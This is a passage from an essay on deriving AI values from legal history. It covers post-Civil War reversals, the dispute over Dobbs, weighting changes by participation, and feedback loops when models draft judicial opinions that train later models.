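American law after the Civil War is a counterexample. By 1870, the Constitution banned slavery, guaranteed equal protection and barred states from denying the vote because of race. The Civil Rights Act of 1875 required equal access to inns, theatres and public transport. The Supreme Court struck down the Act's main provisions in 1883 and upheld segregation in *Plessy* in 1896. Meanwhile, Southern states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

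A trend model's prediction depends on the period its developer chooses. A model trained on the years 1870 to 1900 would have predicted more segregation, while one that compared 1800 with 1900 would have predicted more equality, because slavery had ended in between. ProgressGym can't detect the reversal from emancipation to segregation, because it treats the whole 19th century as one step.

A longer period doesn't reliably solve this. Slavery in the Americas grew for centuries before abolition, so someone in 1750 who looked back 200 years would have seen a long trend in its favour. Reforms of married women's law were also sometimes reversed. New York made mothers equal guardians of their children in 1860 and repealed this two years later.

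People also disagree about which legal changes are progress. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which had protected a right to abortion. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the test from *Casey* as an example of a real former standard that a model might wrongly present as current. A model can avoid that mistake by checking the date, but the date doesn't show whether *Dobbs* was progress. Someone who thinks abortion violates the rights of the fetus will see the decision as a correction, while someone who thinks a ban violates the rights of women will see it as a step backward.

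Still, the fact that a change came later is some evidence in its favour. Opponents predicted that the married women's property acts would ruin family life, and later legislators could see that this hadn't happened. This evidence is stronger if the people affected were free to object. The new voting rules in the South don't meet this condition, because they kept the people they burdened from voting.

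A developer could therefore combine the trend and participation designs by weighting each change by how much say the people it burdened had. This would give little weight to the retreat after Reconstruction and a fair amount to the 1870 and 1882 Acts. I think this is the most promising of these options, though nobody appears to have tested it.

The combined design still relies on a moral standard from outside the legal record, namely that people should have a say in the rules that bind them. Most people in democracies accept this standard, but it doesn't settle who counts. Children, foreigners, future generations and fetuses can't vote, so the design wouldn't resolve the dispute over *Dobbs*.

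### When models write the next corpus

All four designs assume that people write the law and models learn from it. This is becoming less true as lawyers, judges and legislators use models to draft and interpret legal texts, which later models will learn from.

The risk is greatest when models do the work of judges. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues point out in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2024) that common-law judges make law as well as apply it. A model trained on past decisions is likely to be backward-looking and so poor at deciding when an old precedent no longer suits society. In 1954, a model trained on the decisions since *Plessy* would have had many precedents for upholding segregated schools. Human judges learn from old decisions too, and they took 58 years to get from *Plessy* to *Brown*, but they also read the news, meet the parties and live under the rules they make.

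Valvoda and colleagues also worry that if machines decided cases quickly, a bad precedent would spread before anyone had time to challenge it. They are less concerned about models that help lawyers, because a lawyer's argument changes the law only if it persuades a judge. They recommend training models on lawyers' briefs as well as judges' opinions. A judge usually describes the facts after choosing the winner and may leave out precedents that the losing side relied on. Briefs would restore some of the losing side's arguments, although they can't help people who had no lawyer.

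A simple calculation shows how a small imbalance could grow. Suppose that 60% of past opinions on an ambiguous clause in leases favour landlords, and that a model always drafts whichever answer is more common. The model now drafts half of all new opinions, while human judges decide the other half in the same proportions as before. The share of new opinions that favour landlords is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80%

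If the next model and the next judges learn only from these new opinions, the share rises to 90%, even though nobody has changed the lease or the statute. A model that gave each answer as often as it appears in past opinions would keep the share at 60%, but then each tenant's result would depend partly on luck.

Some judges already consult models about what words mean. In a 2024 case about whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing a trampoline, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested that models could help identify the ordinary meaning of legal terms. Pruss and Allen (2025) disagree in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, arguing that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment. Even a model that perfectly predicted what ordinary people think would not make the result democratically legitimate. Insurers also usually write the policies. If developers train models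 on thousands of insurers' documents, the "ordinary" meaning could lean towards the insurers' usage, and a published opinion that adopted it would then become training data.

One proposal is to let software decide minor cases and have human judges hear the appeals. People would still set precedent, but only in the cases that someone appeals. An insurer could accept its losses in cases with bad facts and appeal the ones it might win, just as it now chooses which cases to settle. The judges would see a skewed sample, and their rulings would train the next version of the software. Having people review a random sample of the cases nobody appealed would reduce this problem.

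AI-written law would also weaken the case for the current-law design, because developers whose models draft updates to the law would regain some control over the choice of values. Kolt and colleagues warn of this circularity. They suggest limiting the role of AI systems in lawmaking and ensuring that people can still make consequential decisions and intervene when necessary.

Courts and legislatures could also record which passages a model drafted and whether a person changed them. Developers could then leave unedited passages out of the evidence they use to teach values, while still teaching new models that the resulting rules are law. Adding these labels when a court files an opinion would be much easier than reconstructing them years later.
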